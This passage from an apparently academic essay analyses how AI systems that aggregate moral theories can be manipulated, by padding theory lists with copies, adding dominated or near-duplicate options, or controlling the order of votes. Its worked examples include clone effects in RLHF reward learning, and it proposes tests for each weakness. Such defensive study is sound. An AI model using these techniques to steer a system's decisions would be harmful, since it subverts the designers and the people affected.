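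No rule that weights theories by credence can prevent this. Suppose one list has utilitarianism at 75% and deontology at 25%, and another has three copies of utilitarianism and one of deontology at 25% each. A rule that ignores splitting, where a theory's credence is divided among copies, has to treat the two lists alike. But a designer who really has 75% credence in utilitarianism would write the first list, while padding with extra copies produces the second. A rule that ignores splitting therefore can't prevent padding.

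The remedy has to come from how the designer sets the credences. The designer could first divide credence among broad families of theories, say half to utilitarianism and half to deontology, and then divide each family's share among its members. A new version of utilitarianism would then take credence only from other versions of utilitarianism. This turns padding into splitting, which most rules neutralise. However, people could then dispute where one family ends and another begins. Two-level utilitarianism, for instance, follows moral rules in ordinary situations and calculates consequences when no rule applies, so someone could argue for placing it in either family or for giving it one of its own.

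### Credences from surveys and from context

Taking credences from a survey protects a machine against added copies better than equal weighting does, but not completely. Suppose 80% of respondents have settled views, with 40% of them favouring utilitarianism and 60% deontology, however many versions of each are listed. The other 20% spread their answers evenly over all the entries. With one entry for each theory, utilitarianism gets 42%. Adding two copies of it raises this to 47%, and adding nine raises it to just over 50%. The designer of the questionnaire could do this without any respondent answering dishonestly.

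Szabo and Modgil, whose firefighting robot adjusts its credences to the circumstances, also start from the proportion of people who endorse each theory. They argue that people usually state their moral preferences about generic scenarios, which leave out details such as how much time a machine has to predict consequences. If the robot starts with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology, its credences become about 13% and 87% in the insulin room, after it multiplies the credence in utilitarianism by their factor of 0.1 and rescales both to add up to 1. In the patient's room, it keeps its original credences.

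Their other method takes the smaller of the credence and the factor, then rescales. For the insulin room, this gives 0.1 and 0.4, which rescale to 20% and 80%.

Szabo and Modgil prove that under both methods a suitable choice of factors can turn any set of credences into any other, provided that every theory keeps some credence. They use this to show that the weak Pareto principle can fail, meaning that an option can win even though every theory ranks another option above it. So someone who controls the factors does not need to add copies of a theory, and a designer who does not control them cannot rely on agreement among the theories as a last safeguard.

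The two methods respond differently when a theory is split into several versions, which Szabo and Modgil do not discuss. Multiplication scales each version in proportion, so the total stays the same. Taking the smaller number caps each entry separately, so several entries together can exceed the cap. Suppose each theory scores its preferred room 1 and the other 0. Without splitting, the robot goes to the patient, by 0.4 to 0.2. If someone lists utilitarianism as three versions with 20% each, the cap reduces each to 0.1, for a total of 0.3 against deontology's 0.4. After rescaling, utilitarianism has 43% in the insulin room, so the robot goes there instead, by 0.43 to 0.40.

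### Criteria for counting theories

Rules sensitive to splitting need a principle for when two entries count as the same theory. The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed one in 2014, in a defence of My Favourite Theory. On their principle, two theories are versions of the same theory if and only if the decision-maker is certain never to face a situation in which the two prescribe different things.

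MacAskill and colleagues object that anyone who applies this criterion will have a tiny credence in their favourite theory. In their example, Tracy is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, but she doesn't know how much more. She has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which differ only in a few rare cases. Because the criterion counts all 98 separately, under My Favourite Theory she should do what utilitarianism recommends in a case where every version of prioritarianism forbids it.

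Gustafsson replies that the objection must rest on one of two assumptions. The first is that Tracy should do what is most likely to be right. This relies on My Favourite Option, which can lead a person through a cycle of choices that leaves them worse off. The second is that the versions of prioritarianism belong together. In that case there must be a better way of counting theories, and it can be built into My Favourite Theory. He adds that a bias against theories with an arbitrary element may be justified, because arbitrariness is a fault in a theory.

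This last point is unconvincing in Tracy's case. Her credences should already take account of any fault in prioritarianism, and she still has 98% credence in it. Penalising the theory again when she chooses would count the fault twice. The bias can also run in the other direction. Under quadratic voting with budgets proportional to credence, the same criterion would multiply prioritarianism's votes by √98, or almost ten.

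The criterion is more useful for systems with a limited range of tasks. If the tasks are fixed, a designer could compare two theories on every case the system will ever meet and treat them as one if they always agree. If an assistant accepts any question, the designer cannot be sure that the theories will always agree, because a user can describe a situation in which they differ.

A coarser proposal, which Gustafsson attributes to the philosopher Christian Tarsney, groups together all theories whose scores share a common scale. The decision-maker picks the group with the highest total credence and maximises expected choiceworthiness within it. This helps Tracy if the versions of prioritarianism are comparable with one another. MacAskill and colleagues point out that if they are not, she must still follow utilitarianism, in which she has 2% credence. Gustafsson now rejects My Favourite Theory,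 including this version, because it can require a plan that is worse in expectation according to every theory.

Grouping also lets someone choose the groups to their own advantage. Suppose theory A has 30% credence and favours one option, while B with 25% and C with 45% favour the other, and the stakes are equal. If A and B form a group, its 55% beats C's 45%. A outweighs B within the group, so A's option wins although theories with 70% of the credence oppose it. Ecoffet and Lehman also recommend merging comparable theories into one "virtual" theory before voting. If variance voting follows, the result here is the same, because the rescaling magnifies the small difference between A and B until it has the full weight of 55%.

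Merging only theories that agree on the case at hand would undo the split in the quadratic voting example, since the two forms of deontology would become one again. But it would also merge unrelated theories that happen to agree, reducing their combined vote. And anyone who can add an option that the two forms of deontology rank differently can prevent the merger.

### Discounting near-duplicates

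Each of these criteria is all-or-nothing, so a small change to a copy can turn it into a separate theory. Berriaud (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, proposes weights that vary smoothly instead. Items that are close together under a chosen distance measure share some of their weight, so adding near-duplicates adds little to their combined weight. Berriaud suggests uses such as combining test tasks into a benchmark or choosing questions for a voting advice application. The same idea could be applied to a list of theories, with distance measured by how often two theories disagree.

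Near-duplicates can also affect the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm learns a reward function that scores answers in line with their choices. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard algorithm is not robust to near-duplicate answers. It ranks answers in the same order as their average win rates, which resemble Borda scores, and a near-duplicate can change those averages by giving every other answer another opponent.

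Their alternative gives less weight to answers that are similar to others and more to unusual ones. They prove that adding a near-duplicate then changes the reward function only slightly. They also generated answers to a single prompt, used language models as annotators, and built two sets of comparisons, one with extra near-copies. The copies changed the output of the standard algorithm much more than that of the weighted one.

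The weighting protects against copied answers, which correspond to options, but not against copied voters. A moral theory corresponds to an annotator, and Procaccia and colleagues draw annotators at random with equal probability. If someone recruits more annotators who share one view, the comparisons shift towards that view and the weighting doesn't correct the shift.

Extending the similarity discount to voters would create a new problem. Seventy people who independently reach the same conclusion should count 70 times, and 70 copies of one opinion should count once, but a measure of distance between verdicts cannot distinguish these cases because the answers are identical. Similarly, a designer may have good reasons for giving substantial credence to both utilitarianism and prioritarianism, although they agree on most cases, and the discount would override those reasons. The discount is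 easier to defend when the designer has no credences and would otherwise weight every entry equally.

### How to test a defence

A test for splitting is easy to run and needs no agreement about ethics. A designer can take a fixed set of cases, replace each theory in turn with two, ten and 100 identical copies at the same total credence, and compare the decisions. Any changed decision that isn't due to a tie or a rounding error is a failure. The designer can then use copies that differ from the original in 1% of the cases, and check that decisions change only where the copy and the original disagree. Ecoffet and Lehman's example of splitting is a calculation. They didn't test their trained agents with a split theory, so it is unknown whether unstable training would bring back the problem that equal budgets remove in principle.

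Testing whether extra copies of a theory raise its total credence requires an experiment on whoever supplies the credences. If the credences come from a survey, a random half of the respondents can see a list with one version of utilitarianism and the other half a list with three. Utilitarianism's combined share should be the same in both halves if the extra versions have no effect. If each respondent picks one theory and the share is about 40%, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference requires roughly 1,500 people in each half.

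Methods that merge or discount similar theories should also be tested on theories that are distinct but usually agree, to check that they aren't treated as copies. The copies used in testing should come from someone who knows how the method measures similarity and is trying to defeat it. Procaccia and colleagues' experiment is a useful check on their theorem, but it used one prompt and no adversary, so it is weak evidence of how the method would perform against a deliberate attack.

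## Adding options that nobody would choose

Someone who can't change the theories or their credences may still be able to write the list of options. Under some rules for combining theories, adding an option that the machine doesn't choose can change its choice among the others. Rules under which this can't happen satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives.

### Near-copies under the Borda rule

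Suppose a clerk adds two verdicts to the judge Julia's list: acquit Smith after another hour in his cell, and acquit him after two. Every theory ranks a prompt acquittal just above the first delay, and the first delay just above the second. Nothing else changes. With five options, a theory's favourite gets 4 points and its last choice gets 0.

| Verdict | Utilitarian variant (35%) | Common-sense morality (34%) | Deontological theory (31%) | Borda score |
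|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convict | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Retrial | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2.72 |
| Acquit | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.96 |
| Acquit after one hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.96 |
| Acquit after two hours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.96 |

On the original list, a retrial beat an acquittal by 1.34 to 0.96. With the added options, the acquittal wins, although theories with 69% of the credence rank a retrial above it.

Each near-copy gives a prompt acquittal one extra point from every theory, but gives a retrial an extra point only from the 69% that rank a retrial above an acquittal. The acquittal therefore gains 0.31 points on the retrial with each copy. It started 0.38 points behind, so it takes two copies to put it ahead.

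The clerk could also get a conviction this way. Adding two slightly worse versions of conviction raises its score to 2.70, against 2.64 for a retrial, even though theories with 65% of the credence rank conviction last. By adding enough worse versions of an option, whoever writes the list can make it win, unless every theory ranks the same rival above it.

These sums apply the Borda rule to copies that every theory ranks just below the original. MacAskill and colleagues discuss exact copies, using an example from the philosopher Graham Oddie. Sophie can flip a switch to stop a train, push a large man to stop it, or do nothing. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism (flip, push, do nothing), 30% in a simple Kantianism (do nothing first, the other two tied), and 30% in a sophisticated Kantianism (do nothing, flip, push). Under each theory, an option's score is the number of options ranked below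 it minus the number ranked above it. Weighted by Sophie's credences, flipping scores 0.50, doing nothing 0.40 and pushing −0.90. If the switch can move left or right with the same effect, and Sophie counts these as separate options, doing nothing rises to 0.60 while each way of flipping stays at 0.50.

Under this way of counting, adding an exact copy of an option changes each rival's score by that rival's one-on-one margin over the option. Doing nothing beats flipping by 60% to 40%, so each extra way of flipping adds 0.20 to the score for doing nothing. In Julia's case, exact copies can't change the verdict, because a retrial beats both rivals and no other verdict beats either of them by more.

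Exact copies can also appear without any attacker. In Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, a move into the edge of the grid left the machine where it was. In a corner, two of its four moves therefore had the same effect, and the variance formula counted both.

### Splitting an option's supporters

My Favourite Option is vulnerable to a different kind of copy. Suppose theories with 60% of the credence permit only an acquittal and theories with 40% permit only a conviction. The clerk adds a third verdict, acquittal with an apology on behalf of the court. Half of the credence behind acquittal belongs to theories that require the apology, and half to theories that forbid it. The two forms of acquittal now have 30% each and conviction has 40%, so the rule selects conviction.

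This works only if the copy splits the supporters of the original option. If they are all indifferent to the apology, acquitting with it and acquitting without it each still have a 60% chance of being permissible. If they all prefer the apology, the machine acquits and apologises.

The trick fails on Julia's original list, because only one theory supports each verdict. But it works when combined with splitting a theory, which has no effect on My Favourite Option by itself. Someone could divide the utilitarian variant into two versions that disagree about the wording of the sentence, then list both wordings as options. Each wording would have 17.5%, and the retrial would win with 34%.

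Newberry and Ord's version of the moral parliament has the same weakness, although they don't discuss it. The delegates expect a lottery, so the two groups who favour acquittal have little reason to unite, because their 60 votes would give some form of acquittal a 60% chance however they divided them. Conviction then wins the plurality count with 40 votes. The two groups would agree on one form of acquittal if they knew that a plurality would decide the outcome.

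### The doomsday trolley

Variance voting is most vulnerable to options that are much worse than the rest. Ecoffet and Lehman tested this by adding an action to the classic trolley problem that harms a large number of people. With X people on the main track, the scores are these:

| | Flip the switch | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

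Both theories rank doomsday last, and the trained machine never chose it. Yet adding it made the machine do nothing in many combinations of X and credence where it had previously flipped the switch. The doomsday option increases the variance of the utilitarian scores far more than that of the deontological ones, so the rescaling shrinks the utilitarian preference for the switch. Ecoffet and Lehman also explain the effect in terms of voting power, since utilitarianism uses more of its power than deontology does to vote against doomsday.

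A calculation for five people on the main track, which is not in their paper, shows the size of the effect if the machine rescales over this one decision. Without doomsday, each theory has two options, which become +1 and −1, so the machine flips the switch when its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. With doomsday, the utilitarian scores of −1, −5 and −300 have a standard deviation of about 140. The four-point gap between flipping the switch and doing nothing shrinks to 4/140, or about 0.029. The deontological scores have a standard deviation of about 4.5, so their one-point gap becomes 0.222. Utilitarianism now needs a credence above

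0.222 / (0.222 + 0.029) ≈ 89%.

If the machine instead averages the variance over single-choice episodes with X spread evenly from 1 to 10, the thresholds are these:

| People on the main track | Credence in utilitarianism needed to switch | Credence needed with doomsday |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 97% |
| 5 | 57% | 89% |
| 10 | 37% | 78% |

Averaging therefore doesn't remove the problem, at least if doomsday is available in every situation.

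The added option can also favour utilitarianism. Suppose the machine could attack a bystander while the trolley runs on, which utilitarianism scores −6 and deontology −100. Both theories rank this below doing nothing. With five people on the track and each theory's scores rescaled over this decision alone, the credence utilitarianism needs to prevail falls from 50% to about 1%.

If the bad option scores −u under utilitarianism and −d under deontology, and both penalties are much larger than the other scores, the threshold is close to u / (u + (X − 1)d). For the doomsday case with five people, that is 300/340, or 88%. If both theories scored doomsday at −300, the threshold would be about 20%, the same as with the original scores and no rescaling. Rescaling in effect sets a common scale on which the theories agree about how bad the worst option is, so whoever adds that option can choose the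 scale.

Exact copies have a smaller effect on variance voting. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, one theory scores four options 18, 16, 6 and 0, and another scores them 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both sets have a variance of 54. Counting the last option twice raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, which weakens the second theory, which favours the copied option, relative to the first. The credence the first theory needs for its favourite option to win falls from 40% to about 39%, and no number of copies brings it below 37%.

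### How the rules compare

The Borda rule and variance voting have nearly opposite weaknesses. An option that every theory ranks last adds one point to every other Borda score and changes nothing. Combining the earlier examples with the definitions of the other rules gives this comparison:

| Rule | Adding a near-copy | Adding an option that every theory ranks last |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory, random dictator | No real effect | No effect |
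| My Favourite Option, moral parliament | Can split the original's supporters | No effect |
| Borda rule | Can make the original win | No effect |
| Pairwise majority, if one option beats all the others | No real effect | No effect |
| Expected choiceworthiness on a fixed scale | No real effect | No effect |
| Variance voting | Small change in the theories' weights | Can reverse the choice |
| Nash voting | Untested | No effect in the doomsday experiment |
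| Nash bargaining solution | Almost no effect | Can reverse the choice if the disagreement point depends on the list |

"No real effect" allows for the machine choosing the near-copy instead of the original.

Changing the formula can't fix everything, because of a theorem proved by the economist Kenneth Arrow. As Ecoffet and Lehman summarise it, a voting system that doesn't use chance can't satisfy both independence of irrelevant alternatives and the Pareto condition unless one predetermined theory always decides. The Pareto condition forbids choosing an option when every theory prefers another. Variance voting satisfies the Pareto condition, so it has to violate independence. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting satisfies independence and violates the Pareto condition, but they have no proof. The theorem doesn't apply to expected choiceworthiness, which uses a fixed common scale that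 a voting system doesn't have.

### Deleting dominated options

An option is dominated if some other option is better according to every theory. Doomsday and both delayed acquittals on Julia's list are dominated. A designer could restore the original verdict in both cases by deleting dominated options before applying the rule.

Ecoffet and Lehman point out that this fails if the machine has even a little credence in a third theory that favours doomsday. Suppose the machine has 60% credence in utilitarianism, 39.9% in deontology and 0.1% in a theory that scores doomsday 1 and the other two options 0. Doomsday is no longer dominated, so it stays on the list. With five people on the track, the weighted totals are 0.67 for flipping the switch, 0.74 for doing nothing and −1.41 for doomsday. The third theory scores flipping the switch and doing nothing equally, and doomsday has no chance of winning,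 so the theory changes the result only by keeping doomsday on the list.

An attacker can sometimes change the machine's choice by adding an option, without a third theory. Suppose the machine could keep a trivial promise but let 300 people come to harm. Deontology, which here counts only harm that the machine causes, might score this option at 0.1, slightly above doing nothing, while utilitarianism scores it at −300. The option isn't dominated, because deontology ranks it first. With credences of 60% and 40%, adding it makes the machine do nothing instead of flipping the switch.

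Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that a designer might instead compute the variance only from actions that the machine's current policy takes, but they leave this to future work. One difficulty is that the machine's choices would then affect the weights that determine those choices. They show that variance voting can already have this problem. In a small constructed example, choosing either of two actions leads to situations that raise the variance of the theory favouring that action. That theory then loses weight and the machine switches to the other action, so training alternates between the two and never settles.

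### Bargaining without the bad options

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss bargaining between theories, where independence of irrelevant alternatives is one of the usual assumptions for deriving the Nash bargaining solution. They consider this assumption open to dispute, but they find compelling the weaker condition that adding or removing dominated options must not change the outcome.

Their example is Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and divides his credence between two versions of utilitarianism. One counts all sentient creatures and the other only humans. He has four applications, the last of which is for injecting rats with a huge number of randomly selected chemicals:

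| Application | All sentient creatures | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think Abdullah should decide among the first three as if the fourth had never arrived. Whether he does depends on the disagreement point. They note that a dominated option may shift this point, and in a calculation with equal credences, the shift changes the grant.

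Suppose the disagreement point combines the lowest score that each theory gives any option on the list. Without the rat study, this point is 10 and 0. The disease project improves on it by 5 and 9, for a product of 45, while the other two projects have products of zero. With the rat study on the list, the disagreement point falls to −50 and 0. Cash transfers now improve on it by 60 and 10, for a product of 600, and the disease project by 65 and 9, for 585. Adding a cruel and useless experiment to the list therefore moves the money from the disease project to cash transfers. Allowing lotteries between the projects doesn't change either result. Variance voting also switches from the disease project to cash transfers when the rat study is added.

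Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose calculating the disagreement point only from the Pareto frontier, the options left after deleting dominated ones. They add that variance voting could likewise equalise the variance over the frontier alone, so neither approach has a clear advantage here. With these changes, both approaches fund the disease project whether or not the rat study is on the list. But the frontier depends on which theories have any credence. If someone adds a theory with 0.1% credence that ranks the rat study first, the study joins the frontier and the problem returns. Fixing the disagreement point in advance would avoid this, since the Nash bargaining solution then satisfies the full independence condition, but the designer would still have to choose the point.

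### A wider set of options

A designer could calculate variances or Borda scores over a much larger set of options than those in the case at hand, as Bogosian proposed for variance. Following the economist Amartya Sen, MacAskill and colleagues call such rules broad, and rules that use only the available options narrow. Someone who writes the options for one case cannot influence a broad rule's weights.

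MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer narrow rules, partly because nobody can say where an option ranks among all conceivable options. They acknowledge the drawback and illustrate it with a manager called Jason, who has three job applicants. One is a single mother with no other job prospects, one is a well-qualified graduate from a privileged background, and one is a young black man from a poor background who has other job prospects.

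| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue theory | 30% | Mother, graduate, young man |
| Non-consequentialism | 30% | Graduate, young man, mother |
| Consequentialism | 40% | Young man, mother, graduate |

The Borda scores are 1.10 for the young man, 1.00 for the mother and 0.90 for the graduate, so Jason hires the young man. If the mother withdraws, the graduate beats the young man by 60% to 40%. The mother's application therefore changes which of the other two Jason hires, even though he doesn't hire her.

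MacAskill and colleagues reply to two objections to rules whose results depend on which options are listed. The first is that a person who follows such a rule could lose out through a series of trades, which they think recent work has answered. The second is that such rules encourage tactical voting, which they don't consider a danger with moral theories. Neither reply deals with a dishonest list. The situation usually determines the options for a person thinking alone, but a machine may receive its list from someone who cares about the answer.

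Whoever chooses the wider set can also influence the results. If it contains many catastrophes, the theories' views about catastrophes will largely determine how much each theory counts in ordinary cases. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that even under a broad rule, the choice of option shouldn't depend on whether the set of all possible options contains some dominated ones. Publishing the set before any cases arrive at least lets others see it and recalculate the weights with parts of it removed.

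The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a simpler way to protect against copies, by equalising the gap between each theory's best and worst scores. Copying an option leaves this gap unchanged. But adding doomsday still widens the utilitarian gap far more than the deontological one, and with five people on the track utilitarianism would need about 88% credence. The proposal still gives bad results even with a wide set of options. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose worst outcome is 10 billion people living in agony, and 1% in an absolute ban on lying. Equalising the gaps makes a lie as bad as that outcome, so she isn't allowed to lie to a murderer to save her family.

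### Giving options a size

MacAskill and colleagues' own solution to the problem of copies is a measure, which assigns each option a size so that all the sizes add up to 1. Splitting an option in two divides its size between the parts. An option's Borda score under a theory is then the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. Variance voting likewise weights each score by the option's size.

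In Oddie's example, if each option has a size of one third, flipping the switch scores 0.167, doing nothing 0.133 and pushing −0.30. Dividing the flip into left and right gives each a size of one sixth and changes none of the scores. MacAskill and colleagues add that the rule can then handle infinitely many options, since infinitely many sizes can add up to 1. This matters for a machine that chooses a speed or an angle, where the number of options depends on how finely the designer divides the range.

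Their example uses copies that every theory ranks equally, but the protection is weaker against near-copies ranked just below the original. If the prompt acquittal and its two delayed versions share a size of one third equally, a retrial scores 0.227 and a prompt acquittal 0.196, so Julia orders a retrial. With three delayed versions a retrial still wins, by 0.227 to 0.223, but with four the prompt acquittal wins, by 0.240 to 0.227. The delayed versions then hold most of the shared size, and that size counts in favour of the prompt acquittal because every theory ranks them just below it.

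The measure limits how much copies can achieve, because the total size of the options below a given option in its own family can never exceed the family's share, which here is one third. Conviction starts so far behind that no number of near-copies can make it win. A designer could remove the remaining effect by ignoring comparisons within a family, but would then have to decide which options belong to the same family.

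The sizes themselves can also determine the result. A measured Borda score is the sum, over all rivals, of the rival's size multiplied by the option's one-on-one margin over it, so an option does well by beating large rivals. Jason's margins form a cycle. The mother beats the graduate by 40 points, the graduate beats the young man by 20, and the young man beats the mother by 40. Whoever sets the sizes can therefore get any of the three hired:

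| Size of mother | Size of graduate | Size of young man | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Young man |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Graduate |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Mother |

MacAskill and colleagues explain a measure by comparing the possibilities to a shape's area, with each option covering part of it, but this doesn't tell a designer how large each part should be. Equal sizes are the natural choice for job applicants, but no choice is as natural for a robot's actions. Berriaud's similarity weights could set the sizes automatically, though someone would still have to choose how to measure distance.

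A measure doesn't protect variance voting against very bad options either. If doomsday has a size of 1% and the other two options share the rest equally, the system still needs about 87% credence in utilitarianism to flip the switch and save five people. At a size of 0.01%, it needs about 64%, compared with 50% without doomsday. Variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so an extreme score matters even when its weight is tiny.

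### Rules designed to ignore copies

Voting theorists have developed rules whose winner doesn't change when copies of an option are added. Two of the best known are ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987, and the Schulze method. Both always elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, so they would order a retrial in Julia's case however many near-copies the clerk added.

Ranked pairs sorts the one-on-one victories from largest to smallest and accepts them in that order, skipping any that would complete a cycle with earlier ones. The option that loses none of the accepted contests wins. In Jason's case, the rule accepts the young man's victory over the mother and the mother's over the graduate, both by 70% to 30%. It skips the graduate's 60% to 40% victory over the young man, because that would complete a cycle, so Jason hires the young man. Adding an applicant whom every theory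 ranks just below the mother would not change the result, because that applicant would lose to the young man and beat the graduate, just as the mother does.

Copies of an option don't change this rule's result, but other irrelevant options can. If the mother withdraws, the graduate wins, just as under the Borda rule. No rule that follows the majority when only two options remain can avoid this. In a cycle, the winner loses to one of the other applicants one-on-one, and that applicant gets the job if the third withdraws.

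These rules also have drawbacks. MacAskill and colleagues reject them because they violate updating consistency. The rules also use only rankings, which discards information when theories supply scores. In another of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, two equally credible theories score three options 10, 9 and 0, and 0, 90 and 100. The second option comes close to satisfying both theories, but each pair of options ties at 50% to 50%, so rules based on majorities give a three-way tie, as does the Borda rule.

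### When the other options matter

In some moral theories, whether an act is permissible depends on what else the agent could have done, so a longer list of options can provide relevant information. A theory may permit deception only if honesty would not have worked, or harm only if no less harmful method was available. If a new option shows that such a condition fails, the theory's verdict on the old options should change, even if the machine doesn't choose the new one.

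Suppose a hospital's AI system knows that a sedated patient has an inherited disease, and the patient's sister is about to make a decision that depends on this. The system can tell her or stay silent. It gives equal credence to a theory based on respect for patients' consent and a theory based on welfare, and it scores the options under both theories on a common scale. If nobody can wake the patient, the system presumes under the consent theory that the patient would probably agree to the disclosure. Then doctors find that they could wake the patient and ask, at serious medical risk.

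| | Tell the sister | Stay silent | Wake the patient and ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent theory, if waking is impossible | 2 | 0 | |
| Consent theory, if waking is possible | −8 | 0 | 4 |
| Welfare theory | 3 | 0 | −20 |

If waking the patient is impossible, telling the sister has an expected score of 2.5 and wins. If waking the patient is possible, telling the sister scores −2.5, staying silent scores 0 and waking the patient scores −8, so the machine stays silent. Adding the option to wake the patient reverses the choice between the other two, even though that option loses. The reversal is not a mistake, because bypassing someone's consent is worse when it was possible to ask. A rule that required the theories' own scores to satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives would get this case wrong.

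Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention a different reason for letting the list of options matter. A change in the highest score available to one party in a bargain may change what that party can reasonably hope for, and so what counts as a fair compromise. They think this point has roughly as much merit for theories as for people. However, it concerns fairness between theories, and gives no reason to change any theory's evaluation of the existing options.

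### Telling a reason from an attack

One way to tell the two cases apart is to check whether adding an option changes how each theory compares the old ones. In the hospital case, the consent theory reverses its ranking of telling the sister and staying silent. In the doomsday case, utilitarianism still favors the switch by four points for five people, and deontology still favors doing nothing by one. These comparisons are unchanged, so the different result comes entirely from the rescaling. The same test shows that the delayed acquittals and the rat study changed only the arithmetic.

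A defender of the Borda rule could object that the list of options may be informative even if no theory changes its comparisons. When a theory gives only a ranking, the number of options between two others is some evidence of how far apart they are. In Jason's case, consequentialism puts the mother between the young man and the graduate, which might mean that it strongly prefers the young man to the graduate. This inference is reasonable if the options were included independently of the result, but it fails if someone chose them to fall between two others, and the ranking alone doesn't show which has happened.

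Another test is to add more options of the same kind. Once asking the patient is among the hospital machine's options, adding a second way to ask creates no further objection to telling the sister. Each added copy of a delayed acquittal, however, increases the effect. The effect of doomsday grows with the size of the catastrophe. If utilitarianism scored it at −3,000 instead of −300, the threshold for five people would rise from 89% to about 99%.

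A designer could automate part of this by rerunning each decision with only the winner and one rival at a time. This would expose the problem, because the acquittal loses to a retrial by 31% to 69%. Removing the losing options one at a time isn't enough, because if the clerk adds three delayed acquittals, removing any one of them leaves two, and the acquittal still wins. The pairwise check would also raise an alarm whenever the majorities form a cycle, as they do in Jason's case, even if nobody has interfered. It suits the Borda rule better than variance voting over a single decision, because rescaling scores for only two options removes all information about the stakes.

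None of these checks catches a false option. If a clerk tells the hospital's machine that the patient could be woken when this is impossible, the consent theory changes its verdict for a reason that would be good if the claim were true. The machine stays silent, and the rule and the theories pass every test. Somebody has to ask the doctors whether they can wake the patient.

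## Changing the order of decisions

Someone who can't change the theories, the credences or the list of options may still be able to choose which question a machine considers first, and whether it considers several questions together or one at a time. This gives them no advantage if the machine maximises expected choiceworthiness on a fixed scale and compares every option. Rules that use a series of majority votes are much easier to exploit.

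### Majorities that run in a circle

Newberry and Ord describe three theories, each with a third of the credence:

| Theory | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Theory 1 | A, B, C |
| Theory 2 | B, C, A |
| Theory 3 | C, A, B |

A beats B by two-thirds to one-third, B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A. They count this cycle as a major theoretical defect of the moral parliament, and note that My Favourite Option shares it.

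Suppose the machine compares two options, drops the loser and matches the winner against the next option on the list:

| Order | First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A beats B | C beats A | C |
| B, C, A | B beats C | A beats B | A |
| C, A, B | C beats A | B beats C | B |

The last option to enter always wins, because the only option that could beat it has already lost. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose which of the three options wins.

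Adding a fourth option can produce a winner that every theory ranks below another option. Let D be a version of A with a pointless extra harm, so that every theory ranks it directly below A. If the options are compared in the order C, A, B, D, then C beats A, B beats C, and D beats B, because the two theories that rank A above B also rank D above B. D wins, although all three theories rank A above it.

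This method fails if one option beats every rival one-on-one, because that option wins whenever it enters. Cycles among three options are also fairly rare. If three equally credible theories each ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations would produce one, or about 6%. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) contrasts the knockout above, called the amendment procedure, with the successive procedure. In the successive procedure, the options come up one at a time, and the first one that a majority prefers to all the remaining options wins. The order can then matter even without a cycle. Any option that can win a knockout in some order can also win under the successive procedure.

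In the case of Julia, a judge, a retrial beats both other verdicts one-on-one, so it wins a knockout in any order. But under the successive procedure, a clerk who wants an acquittal can ask about the retrial first. Only common-sense morality, with 34% of the credence, ranks a retrial above both conviction and acquittal, so it is eliminated. Acquittal then beats conviction by 65% to 35%.

### McKelvey's theorem

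The best-known result on agenda control comes from McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*. It concerns options that vary continuously along two or more dimensions, such as a pair of tax rates. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is nearer to it. Unless some point is unbeaten, which almost never happens in such a space, a chain of majority votes links any point to any other. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, list what a person setting the agenda needs in order to exploit this:

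- The setter knows every voter's preferences.
- Voters vote honestly at each step, even when they barely prefer one option to the other.
- The setter is free to choose the order of the options, how many there are and how far apart they lie.

*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) replaces the assumption about distance with weaker ones, that preferences are continuous and that no two voters have the same preferences in any small region. The setter can then reach nearly any point, "even Pareto dominated points".

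For example, an AI system might recommend taxes on carbon and meat while giving no moral theory more than half of its credence. The ideal rate is 10% for both taxes under a cautious theory, 14% for carbon and 10% for meat under a climate theory, and 10% for carbon and 14% for meat under an animal theory. Both taxes start at 11%.

| Vote | Current rates (carbon, meat) | Proposed rates | Theories in favour |
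|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11%, 11% | 12.9%, 12.9% | Climate, animal |
| 2 | 12.9%, 12.9% | 12.9%, 7.2% | Cautious, climate |
| 3 | 12.9%, 7.2% | 7.2%, 7.2% | Cautious, animal |
| 4 | 7.2%, 7.2% | 16.7%, 16.7% | Climate, animal |

Each proposal is slightly closer to the ideals of two theories than the current rates are, so it wins. After four votes, the taxes are much further from every theory's ideal than they were at the start.

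Feld and colleagues argue that real agenda setters have less power than the theorem suggests. They measure this power by the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. A median line has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. If the yolk is small, moving the outcome away from the centre takes a very long agenda or proposals that swing wildly across the space. The proposals in the tax example swing back and forth, which a person watching might notice.

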